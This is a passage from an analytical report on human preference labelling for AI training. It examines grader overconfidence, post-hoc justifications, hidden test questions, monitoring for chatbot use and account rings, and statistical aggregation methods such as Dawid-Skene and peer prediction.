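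Koriat also used pairs of lines and shapes where many people misjudge which is longer or larger. On the items that most people got right, the more confident answer was correct 85.9% of the time. On those that most people got wrong, it was correct only 19.9% of the time, while the less confident answer was correct 31.9% of the time. People tended to be more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it was correct. He gives the example of two people deciding whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, where the more confident person is more likely to be wrong.

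Koriat proposes that people draw a few cues from a shared pool, choose the option that most of those cues favour, and feel more confident when the cues agree. Suppose 70% of the cues in the pool favour a fluent false answer and each grader considers five at random. About 84% of graders will choose the false answer. All five cues will favour the false answer for 16.8% of graders and the true answer for only 0.2%. So about 69 in 70 of the graders with the most reason to feel certain will be wrong.

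Koriat and Yehudai (2026) report in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* that researchers have found this pattern in many domains. It also appears in judgments of personal taste, where confidence predicts what other people will choose. Their own analysis, which covers related judgments about memory, suggests that people share cues less when a question brings little to mind. If that carries over to grading, graders may make scattered errors on completely unfamiliar topics and the same errors on half-familiar ones.

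Response speed has the same drawback as confidence. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) cite research showing that people feel surer of answers they reach quickly, and that people with minority opinions express them more slowly. An expert who stops to check a drug dose and then disagrees with the other graders could therefore look like the least reliable of them.

Wen's study gives some evidence from actual grading. After the model was trained with RLHF, the reading evaluators accepted more of its false answers with 100% confidence. The students who graded programs also accepted more faulty ones, but mostly with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were.

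How graders are paid also affects the confidence they report. The reading evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, however sure they were. The students earned $9 if they claimed certainty and were right and $1 if they were wrong. Claiming 75% confidence paid $4 or $2, and claiming 50% paid $2 either way. A student who thought the odds were even would have earned an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by honestly reporting 50%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage the 50% option, and they warn against reading these answers as true probabilities. A supplier that wants honest confidence ratings needs a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

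Even honest ratings would not solve the problem of shared mistakes, and weighting labels by preference strength, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, would make it worse.

### Written reasons

A supplier can also ask graders to explain their choices. This makes careless work harder, but people can give plausible reasons for a choice they never made.

Wu, whose experiments showed how little flipped labels affect accuracy, also ran an experiment with 50 people on Prolific. Each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better answer in each pair. After some of these choices, participants saw the answer they had picked on a new page and were asked to justify their choice in writing. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the participant had chosen it.

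Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. Their explanations after a swap were as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time to write. One participant preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, for "specific and accurate information".

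In 34.5% of the swaps, however, the explanation described the answer the person had originally chosen, so a reviewer who compared it with the answer on the page could have noticed a mismatch. In 21%, it described the answer that had been swapped in, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either, so in more than half of the swaps the explanation gave a reviewer no sign that anything was wrong.

Some participants probably noticed more than they said, since nine who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The page displayed only one answer, while professional platforms often keep both in view, so real graders could miss swaps at quite a different rate. Language models sorted the explanations into these groups, with some manual checking. The experiment tested whether people notice a reversed choice, not whether their original choices were right.

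Even so, it shows that a written justification is weak evidence that a label is correct. Suppose 80% of labels are correct, and graders write a convincing reason for 95% of the correct labels and 85% of the wrong ones. A convincing reason should then raise a reviewer's confidence in the label from 80% to only about 82%. A reason is stronger evidence if it contains a claim that someone else can check. For example, a reviewer can look up "this dose is above the legal maximum", whereas "this answer is clearer and more professional" fits almost any label.

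### Error or a difference of taste?

A label that most graders disagree with may still be legitimate. *Diverging Preferences* found that graders were divided over 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and ambiguous prompts played a part in about a fifth of each. Factual or other errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

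These figures don't show that graders rarely make mistakes, because they cover only pairs on which the graders disagreed and so exclude any false answer that fooled all of them. The researchers could also have missed errors that required expertise to spot.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left the matter open. They could choose more than one label but had to explain each. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

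One item paired the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the claim as true and another marked it as false. Both later rejected their own reasoning, because the first statement gave no maximum price. If a label counts as wrong when its annotator later rejects the reasoning behind it, 188 of the 500 items had at least one wrong label, although the researchers had deliberately drawn on items that people disagreed about. An average of 1.5 labels per item passed this test, so much of the disagreement was genuine.

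The method works for slips, since people can recognise these when they look again, but it is much less useful for ignorance or fraud. An unqualified grader who believes a false chemical claim will probably still believe it a month later, and a fraudulent one has a strong incentive to defend their work. The annotators also judged one another's explanations, but this only helps if some of them know the subject.

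Whether a label can be wrong depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum. At one end, tasks have a true label, and disagreement among graders obscures it. At the other end, graders must draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement is worth recording.

| Task | When is a label wrong? | How can someone tell? |
|---|---|---|
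| Arithmetic, code, drug doses | The grader preferred a false answer for its accuracy | Calculate, run the code or look it up |
| Following an explicit instruction, such as a word limit | The grader overlooked a breach | Reread the prompt and the answer |
| Professional work, such as counselling or legal drafting | The choice goes against the standards of the profession | Ask several qualified people separately |
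| Humour, style, contested values | The label does not reflect the grader's own view | Often only the grader knows |

Consistent labels can still be wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists both preferences and errors among the ways annotators cause disagreement, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But a preference for short answers and a tendency to believe fluent false ones can both be systematic.

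Judgments about values are especially difficult to check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the most inconsistent graders from its data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The paper argues that people often answer such questions without having a real opinion. That may be true, but there is no independent answer to show which set of verdicts was better, and removing inconsistent graders could also remove a point of view.

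Many pairs of answers involve both fact and taste. One answer may give the correct dose curtly while the other is kind but slightly wrong. A developer can ask separately which answer is accurate and which the grader prefers, so that a pharmacist can check the first judgment without overruling the second. This helps only partly, because the graders in Hosking's study let their overall impression affect their answers to separate questions about facts.

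Fraud still matters when the question is purely one of taste. Suppose a grader pastes in a chatbot's verdict on which of two poems is funnier. A developer who wanted to know what people find funny has then paid for a chatbot's opinion, and can't tell this from the label because either choice would have been acceptable.

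## Can tests and monitoring catch a bad grader?

Suppliers can catch many careless graders and the cruder kinds of fraud by checking one person at a time. They are much less likely to catch a grader who relies on a good chatbot or believes a false answer.

| Check | Most likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location | Invented people, ordinary VPN use | Rented accounts whose real owner passes the check |
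| Credentials | Invented degrees | Someone else working under a real degree |
| Qualification test | People who lack the knowledge | Chatbot users, people who later stop trying |
| Hidden test questions | Careless graders | Chatbot users, saboteurs, errors on untested topics |
| Timing and behaviour | Automated agents, copying and pasting | A chatbot on a second device |
| Review by senior graders | Gibberish, explanations that don't fit the choice | Errors that the reviewer shares |

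### Who is behind the account?

Platforms use much the same "know your customer" identity checks as banks. These make it hard to register a fake person, but the owner of a rented account is real and can pass every check before handing over the password. According to AlgorithmWatch, account sharing is common in gig work and isn't always organised crime. Sometimes family members take turns on one account.

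Internet addresses can expose a carelessly run ring of accounts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related addresses, a possible sign of coordination, compared with none on Prolific. A ring could avoid this pattern by giving each account its own residential proxy. But Mugo, the man who said he had lost 40 Outlier accounts, was sure the platform had not caught him through his proxies. If he was right, it used some other signal.

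A platform could also repeat the face check at random moments during the work. The owner of a rented account would then have to be available whenever the tasker was working, which would make renting less convenient. Repeated checks would not stop owners who are willing to stay available, like the paid stand-ins in the FBI's warning.

Calling a university can expose a fake degree, though the former queue manager at Remotasks said nobody there verified degrees. Even a genuine degree doesn't show who is doing the grading now or whether they know the particular topic.

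### Tests before hiring

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper describes how the company chose its contractors in the early 2020s. Applicants ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI compared their choices with those of its researchers, looking for roughly 75% agreement. The researchers also rated answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. This selected people who shared the researchers' judgment, which makes sense for questions of tone or policy but works for chemistry questions only if the researchers know the chemistry.

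Suppliers now do much of the work of selecting graders. At Mercor, according to 凤凰网, other workers also review what the experts write at a later stage. An AI interview like Katya's, with specific questions about a CV, should catch people who can't discuss their supposed career, though someone with a chatbot on a second screen may still pass.

The same problem affects any unsupervised online test, because a person using a chatbot can pass any test the chatbot can pass. A supplier could set questions that current chatbots get wrong, but experts would have to write them and replace them as models improve. The test would also have to resemble the job, because a grader who passes an unusually hard exam unaided can still use a chatbot for the ordinary work.

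### Hidden test questions

Hidden test questions continue the testing after hiring. The supplier mixes tasks with known answers into a grader's ordinary work and counts how many the grader gets right. If a grader is right with probability p on each of 20 questions and needs 16 to pass, then

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 16 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. A grader who is right 90% of the time passes 95.7% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time passes 23.8% of the time. The next table keeps the pass mark at 80% and varies the number of questions. The last column assumes ten minutes per question.

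| Questions | Pass mark | 90% grader passes | 80% grader passes | 70% grader passes | Time per grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93.0% | 67.8% | 38.3% | 1.7 hours |
| 20 | 16 | 95.7% | 63.0% | 23.8% | 3.3 hours |
| 50 | 40 | 99.1% | 58.4% | 7.9% | 8.3 hours |
| 100 | 80 | 99.9% | 55.9% | 1.6% | 16.7 hours |

Fifty questions separate good graders from poor ones quite well. But testing 10,000 graders this way would take about 83,000 paid hours and produce no new labels, and experts would have to prepare the answers. Even with 100 questions, it is hard to tell whether a grader whose accuracy is close to the pass mark is above or below it.

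Repeating a short test also makes good graders more likely to fail at some point. Someone who is right 90% of the time and takes the 20-question test every month has a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year. A supplier that removed people after a single failure would lose many good graders.

An unqualified grader is more accurate on some questions than others, which the arithmetic does not account for. Suppose a grader is right on 95% of easy pairs but only 30% of pairs that need expertise, which make up one pair in twenty. This grader would pass a 20-question test with the same mix 99% of the time. If all 20 questions needed expertise, the grader would almost certainly fail, while an expert who is right 90% of the time would still pass in 95.7% of cases. A supplier therefore needs a separate hard test for each subject, which multiplies the cost.

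Graders can also learn to recognise test questions. Suppose someone recognises two-thirds of them, gets 95% of those right, and tosses a coin on everything else. They will score 80% on average and pass a 20-question test 63% of the time, although half their ordinary labels are wrong. Small sets of questions are the easiest to recognise, because graders see the same questions again or share them with others.

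Some tests are not disguised. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study that collected labels on posts about well-being, three of every 30 items told participants which label to select. The study excluded the work of anyone who failed at least two of the three. If there were only two options, a person clicking at random would fail this check only half the time, and a chatbot can pass it by following the instructions.

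### Why preference pairs make poor tests

A hidden test needs an answer that competent people agree on, and most preference pairs don't have one. One prompt in the HelpSteer dataset is a request for the history of the bed. Both answers trace it from simple platforms through medieval canopies to the variety of beds sold today. A thoughtful grader could choose either, so marking one choice wrong would test whether the grader shares the examiner's taste.

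Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how much this matters. In their model, a grader judges each pair carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise tosses a coin. A careful grader chooses answer A with the same probability as the population of careful people. If an expert labels the same pair, the chance that the two labels match is

P(match) = (1 + c·η) / 2.

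The number c measures how strongly a careful grader and the expert lean the same way. For a single pair, it is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful grader chooses A and q is the probability that the expert does. In practice, the supplier uses the average of c over many pairs. When opinion on a pair is evenly split, c is zero and the supplier can't learn anything about the grader's effort from an expert check.

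They propose a cheaper check called self-consistency monitoring. The supplier gives the grader some pairs twice and counts how often the two choices match. The formula is the same, with c replaced by 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the chance that a careful grader in effect guesses on the second attempt.

Suppose a supplier wants to distinguish a grader who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. In the close pairs below, 70% of careful graders and 90% of experts prefer the same answer. In the clear pairs, 95% of both do. The last row assumes that careful graders repeat their own choice 95% of the time.

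| Check | Always careful: labels match | Careful 80% of the time: labels match | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close pairs | 66.0% | 62.8% | about 2,400 |
| Expert, clear pairs | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Same grader asked twice | 95.0% | 86.0% | about 110 |

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with real datasets. They calculate a limit on how well any test of the labels could perform, even one that used the true preference probabilities. On three of their four datasets, an inspector would need 100 to 500 labels per grader to bring the error down to a reasonable level. For a grader who produces 1,000 labels a week, that means rechecking a few hundred each week. They point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts label the data themselves, but would then need a way to check the experts.

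Self-consistency needs fewer checks because it measures only whether graders repeat their earlier choices. The model assumes that a grader who makes no effort chooses at random. But someone who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier choices every time, so they will look very careful. An unqualified grader who reliably falls for fluent false answers will also look careful, and one who asks the same chatbot both times probably will too. The method is therefore good at finding inattention but almost useless for finding systematic error.

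Careful people may also be less consistent than the model assumes. The model uses the same δ for every pair, but people probably change their minds more often when two answers are nearly equal. The inconsistent scores in PRISM, described earlier, also suggest this. If so, a supplier that mostly repeats close pairs will mistake honest changes of mind for carelessness.

### Choosing better hidden questions

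In a second paper, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for a hidden question. Its answer should be nearly certain, and it should look like ordinary work. They use an existing reward model to find such pairs. The model estimates the probability that one answer is better, and they keep the pairs with the largest value of

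certainty = 2 · |P(A preferred to B) − ½|.

A probability of 0.5 gives a certainty of 0, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.98. The paper checked this measure against human labels in six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. The paper recommends using a few tens to a hundred hidden questions and suggests that experts review the selection.

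They then tried two kinds of hidden test with 90 people on Prolific. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were tests. For half the participants, the tests were ordinary pairs that the reward model scored with high confidence. The other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both tests right.

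| Hidden questions | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good graders from weaker ones somewhat better, but the four-point advantage could be due to chance, because each half had only 45 people and each person judged only seven other pairs. One of the instructions also told participants to choose an answer on how to humiliate a former partner online, although their general task was to pick the safer answer. Someone who judged the answers carefully but overlooked the instruction would have failed.

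The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether such tests predict accuracy on hard pairs. Choosing questions by a reward model's confidence tends to select pairs that an unqualified grader can judge. It also favours pairs that a chatbot can judge, since a language model has already done so. If the reward model learned to prefer fluent false answers, it may confidently select a question with the wrong answer, and experts who judge that question correctly will fail it.

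### Paying for careful work

A supplier can also use test results to set pay. Both papers model a contract between a company and a grader in which the company cannot see how hard the grader works. The grader values money but dislikes effort and risk, and each improvement in quality takes more effort than the last. The company wants good labels at low cost. The papers compare what the company can achieve with an ideal case in which it can observe effort directly.

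In the first paper, Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts. One pays a fixed bonus to graders who pass a test. The other pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. With n checks, the company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to

- 1 / √(I·n·log n) for the fixed bonus
- 1 / (I·n) for proportional pay.

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to about 44% of its former size with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. No contract shrinks the loss faster than proportional pay. The bonus does worse because a more precise test lets graders ease off until their quality is just high enough to pass, so the company keeps facing borderline cases.

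The Fisher information, I, measures how much one check reveals about a grader's effort. Here it equals c² / (1 − c²η²). For a grader who is careful 80% of the time, I is 0.11 for an expert check on one of the close pairs above and 1.68 for a repeated pair. One repeated pair therefore reveals about as much about effort as 15 expert checks.

These results depend on the assumption that good labels require effort. But a grader who uses a chatbot can pass the checks with hardly any work, so a larger bonus can make cheating more profitable. A bonus also can't give an unqualified grader the missing knowledge, although it might persuade some to skip questions they can't answer.

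### Watching how people work

A platform can record when a grader copies, pastes, types or leaves the page. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends logging keystrokes, mouse paths and changes of window, on the grounds that human movements are hard for automated agents to imitate consistently. Most of the evidence on such monitoring comes from surveys with written answers.

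Xu and Malkin recorded such signals from 250 respondents. They flagged anyone who admitted using a chatbot, who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted text at least once for every open question. These criteria flagged 8% of participants in the standard survey on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The researchers had no independent record of who had used a chatbot, so they could not check how many of the flags were right.

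Other signals worked less well. Suspected chatbot users switched windows more often than others, but many other people also switched often. The suspected users clicked about as often as everyone else and were no faster. Their median time was 606 seconds, compared with 372 for the rest, although that difference could be due to chance. Yet *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use in their own studies cited unusually fast work as a warning sign. Speed may reveal low effort, but a slow grader could still be using a chatbot.

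Restricting language model use helps to some extent. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model on a summarizing task. Asking them not to and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But workers who had been asked not to use one wrote summaries with fewer of the essential details. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless or irrelevant answers. Another 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had tampered with the page.

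Grading preference pairs leaves even fewer traces than answering a survey. A grader can copy two answers into a chatbot, read its verdict and click a button, without pasting anything back. Xu and Malkin's first rule requires both copying and pasting, so it would miss this. A grader who photographs the screen with a phone instead leaves no trace in the browser.

Fully automated agents are easier to catch, at least for now. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. The cost per survey ranged from a little electricity to $1.81. No single check caught all the agents, and different agents failed different checks. Five always followed an instruction hidden on the page where people would not see it. Two others always tried to paste text, which the page recorded. The last two always failed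 reCAPTCHA v3, an automated test for bots. Together, these three checks would have caught every run, but nobody had adapted the agents to avoid them.

The agents' writing revealed them more clearly than their behaviour or ratings did. That is a problem for preference grading, where graders often submit only a single choice. A supplier that also asks for a written reason at least has some text to examine.

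### Can a label reveal a chatbot?

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to identify machine-made judgments using no written explanation from the judge. They trained a detector on examples of human and machine judgments, using the scores and features of the judged texts, including length, readability and style. The detector looks for known habits of language models, such as favouring long or confident answers.

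The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged judgments that came from a machine with the share of machine judgments caught. Random guessing scored about 50%. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of preference pairs, the detector scored 63.9% on single judgments and 85.0% on batches of 16. A working grader supplies far more than 16 labels, so a supplier could examine larger batches and might get better results.

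But the HelpSteer3 judgments also recorded how strong each preference was. When the researchers used only which answer won, as most reward models do, the score fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. Mixing several chatbots also made detection harder. On HelpSteer2, where each answer has several ratings, the score fell from 99.8% to 66.9%. Larger models and those trained to reason were harder to detect, so today's best models are probably harder still.

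The detector could also mistake a person for a machine, because a human grader who likes long, confident answers has the same habits as many chatbots. A grader who uses a chatbot could overrule it now and then to look more human. Li and colleagues compared purely human judgments with purely machine ones, so their scores don't measure how well the method handles a mixture of the two.

### What reviewers can see

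Senior graders can read a whole piece of work and judge whether it makes sense. They are good at catching gibberish, ignored instructions and explanations that describe the wrong answer. They catch factual errors only if they know the subject and have time to check.

The documents obtained by Cox at 404 Media show how reviewers on OpenAI projects look for chatbot use. Reviewers are not allowed to use GPTZero or any other AI detector; according to one document, these tools are unreliable. They are also not allowed to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. According to the same document, they should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and keep their reasons from the person under suspicion, who could use them to hide chatbot use better next time.

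The clues include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. That shows how suspicious the reviewers are, but nobody can say how often they are right without a record of who used a chatbot.

The ban on detectors is sensible, since Xu and Malkin cite several studies in which detectors performed badly, particularly on short texts. Human judgment also has limits. Two raters in their study agreed on many suspicious responses but not all. They accepted 11 participants whom the copying and self-report rules had flagged, and suspected six whom the rules had passed. A grader who edits a chatbot's explanation, or writes a short one after copying its verdict, may leave no sign for a reviewer to notice.

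### The cost to honest graders

When few graders cheat, even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest graders than cheaters. Suppose a check catches 80% of graders who use chatbots and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 graders use chatbots, it flags 80 of them and 45 honest graders. If only 20 do, it flags 16 of them and 49 honest graders, so about three-quarters of those flagged are honest.

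Some checks are more likely to flag certain kinds of honest graders. A check for copying and pasting may flag someone who copies a phrase to look up an unfamiliar term, or who pastes in text drafted in a separate document. Reviewers looking for chatbot text may suspect a careful second-language speaker whose prose is polished and slightly formal. Using a translation tool may break the rules without affecting which answer the grader chose.

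In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed chatbot use. Of these, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers and 16% withheld payment. The paper warns against penalising people on such unreliable signals. Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless of suspicion. Academic studies can do this cheaply, but a supplier that always paid would reward fraud. It could still pay suspected graders until it had stronger evidence, and ask them to repeat a few tasks under supervision.

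Not telling suspected graders why they were flagged makes evasion harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct, because innocent graders can't explain their habits. At least some mistakes do come to light, since Scale's spreadsheets, described earlier, listed some workers as "mistakenly banned". A second reviewer who didn't know about the first one's suspicion could catch other mistakes without revealing the clues to the grader.

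Closer monitoring also collects more personal data from people who have done nothing wrong. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Outlier under the EU's data protection law, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints concern identity checks and screen monitoring, and noyb questions whether the company can lawfully collect so much information, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing.

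## What does comparing graders with one another reveal?

A supplier that doesn't know the right answers can still give the same pairs to several graders and measure how often they agree. This is a good way to find people who answer at random. It can also correct isolated mistakes, but when most graders make the same mistake, their answer is usually taken as correct.

### Agreement and majority votes

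Suppose two graders are each right with probability a and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)².

Two graders agree on 68% of pairs whether each is right 80% of the time or 20% of the time. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors would fit an accuracy of either 84% or 16%. An accuracy of 16% is absurd for a whole project, but less so for a single kind of question on which a fluent false answer misleads most people.

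Agreement also depends on the instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three experts judge each answer. When they were instructed to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The experts may have judged more accurately, or may just have had fewer small faults to disagree about.

Even experts often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, sometimes because only one of them called a tie. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. The labels alone can't show which group was right. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because unanimous pairs tend to be easier.

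A developer who wants one label per pair can take a majority vote. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But a simple vote counts a careless grader as much as a careful one.

### The Dawid-Skene method

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight the votes without an answer key. They wanted to recover patients' true answers from conflicting records. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their method has been a workhorse of crowdsourcing ever since. It has four steps:

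1. Guess the correct label for each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate how often each grader is right.
3. Use the graders' estimated accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be the better one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using these probabilities instead of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose graders X, Y and Z judge the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 60. Z disagrees with the other two on 25, Y on 10 and X on 5. If the majority is always right, X is right 95% of the time, Y 90% and Z 75%.

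Combining the votes starts with converting each grader's accuracy, a, into odds, a / (1 − a), which gives 19 for X, 9 for Y and 3 for Z. The odds that one side is right are the product of its graders' odds divided by the product of the other side's. When X disagrees with Y and Z, the odds that the majority is right are 9 × 3 / 19, or 1.42, a probability of 59%. In the next round, X therefore gets partial credit for those five pairs, and Y and Z lose some credit.

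| | Start | After one update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy of X | 95.0% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| Estimated accuracy of Y | 90.0% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Estimated accuracy of Z | 75.0% | 71.9% | 70.7% |
| Chance that Y and Z are right when X disagrees | 59% | 51% | 21% |

The method uses X's choice instead of the majority's on those five pairs. It rates X the most reliable because X agrees with Y on 85 pairs and with Z on 70, while Y and Z agree on only 65.

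Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference pairs with three possible verdicts: A, B or a tie. Each grader has a confusion matrix, a table C whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that the grader gives verdict k when the truth is t. The matrix can record habits such as calling too many ties. Step 3 then becomes

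P(truth is t) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, k₁) × C₂(t, k₂) × …,

where π(t) is the overall frequency of t and k₁, k₂ and so on are the graders' verdicts.

Developers usually treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote in training, but Huang and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight that rises with agreement among reliable graders. An even split gets half the maximum weight. They report better results than standard training, but the method also gives more weight to any mistake that all the reliable-looking graders make.

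The Dawid-Skene method rests on strong assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two: graders behave the same way throughout, and their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Graders must also do better than chance on the whole, because in the example, accuracies of 1.7%, 13.8% and 29.3% would fit the data equally well if every verdict were reversed. A formula in *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on building training data from unreliable sources, guarantees that at most 1.8% of the combined labels will be wrong if 50 independent graders label every pair and are right 70% of the time on average. The guarantee disappears as that average falls to 50%.

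### When graders make the same mistakes

A grader's accuracy depends on how hard the pair is. The unqualified grader in the hidden-test example was right on 95% of easy pairs and 30% of hard ones, or about 92% overall. Suppose an expert is right on 98% of easy pairs and 90% of hard ones, or 97.6% overall. If two of these unqualified graders choose a fluent false answer and the expert chooses the true one, the Dawid-Skene method gives the false answer a 75% chance of being right. The method errs because it judges the graders on a hard pair by their overall accuracy, which comes mostly from easy pairs. Huang and colleagues say that their reliability scores account for difficulty, but this seems overstated because they use the same confusion matrix for a grader on every pair.

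Graders' errors aren't independent either. The 100 pairs above could also have come from two people, X and Y, who mostly copied the same chatbot, and a specialist, Z, who worked alone. The method would still rate Z as the worst of the three. The same happens when honest graders share a misconception. If fewer than about a third are qualified, as in the earlier threshold example, the majority is usually wrong and the experts look unreliable.

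Graders who use chatbots may be particularly hard to distinguish from crowdworkers. Jha had three open-weight language models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model. Two people who use the same chatbot may therefore disagree quite often, which makes the copying harder to detect.

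A ring of accounts can create false agreement on purpose. If one operator controls a share f of the accounts and the platform picks three graders at random for each pair, the ring holds at least two of the three votes with probability

3f² − 2f³.

The ring can also win with a single vote if an honest grader makes a mistake. The last column of the table assumes that honest graders are right 80% of the time and that the ring always votes for the worse answer.

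| Share of accounts in the ring | Ring holds a majority | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10.4% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 41.0% |

The 4% row corresponds to Mugo's 40 accounts in a project with 1,000 graders. Voting protects fairly well against a ring of that size, as long as the platform assigns pairs at random. If graders can choose their own tasks, the operator can send several accounts to the same pair.

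Dawid-Skene weighting can help the ring by giving its labels too much weight. If two of the three graders on a set of pairs are ring accounts that always give the same label, the method rates both as 100% accurate and rates the honest grader by how often they agree with the ring. A supplier can look for accounts that agree unusually often, but two good experts also agree on most easy pairs, and the ring's operator can add a few random differences between the accounts' labels. Identical wrong answers to hidden test questions would be stronger evidence of a ring.

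### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores graders by how much their answers reveal about other graders' answers. One version, correlated agreement, rewards two graders for giving the same label to the same item and penalises them when their labels for two different items match.

Suppose graders label comments as toxic or not, 5% of comments are toxic, and honest graders are right 90% of the time. Two honest graders agree on 82% of comments. A lazy grader who always answers "not toxic" agrees with an honest one on 86%, so simple agreement favours the lazy grader. A fairer score subtracts how often two graders' answers match when they label different comments. The lazy grader and an honest one still match 86% of the time, so the lazy grader scores zero. Two honest graders match only 76% of the time, so they score about 6 points.

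Other versions use probabilities. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, scores a source by

log P(other answer, given this source's answer) − log P(other answer).

Suppose a grader's choice raises the predicted chance that a colleague will choose a particular answer from 50% to 80%. The grader earns log 1.6, or 0.47, if the colleague chooses that answer and loses 0.92 if the colleague chooses the other one.

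None of this stops people who copy the same chatbot, since their answers predict one another very well. To address this, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) has the developer label the items with a chatbot too. The correlated-agreement score is then calculated separately for each group of items that the chatbot labeled the same way, and the results are averaged.

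For example, suppose a chatbot prefers answer A in 100 pairs, but careful people prefer B in 20 of them. Honest graders report the careful preference 90% of the time, so they choose B in 26% of the pairs. Two honest graders agree 82% of the time on the same pair and 61.5% of the time on different pairs, and their score is the difference, 20.5 points. A grader who copies the chatbot always chooses A, which matches an honest grader 74% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, so the copier scores zero.

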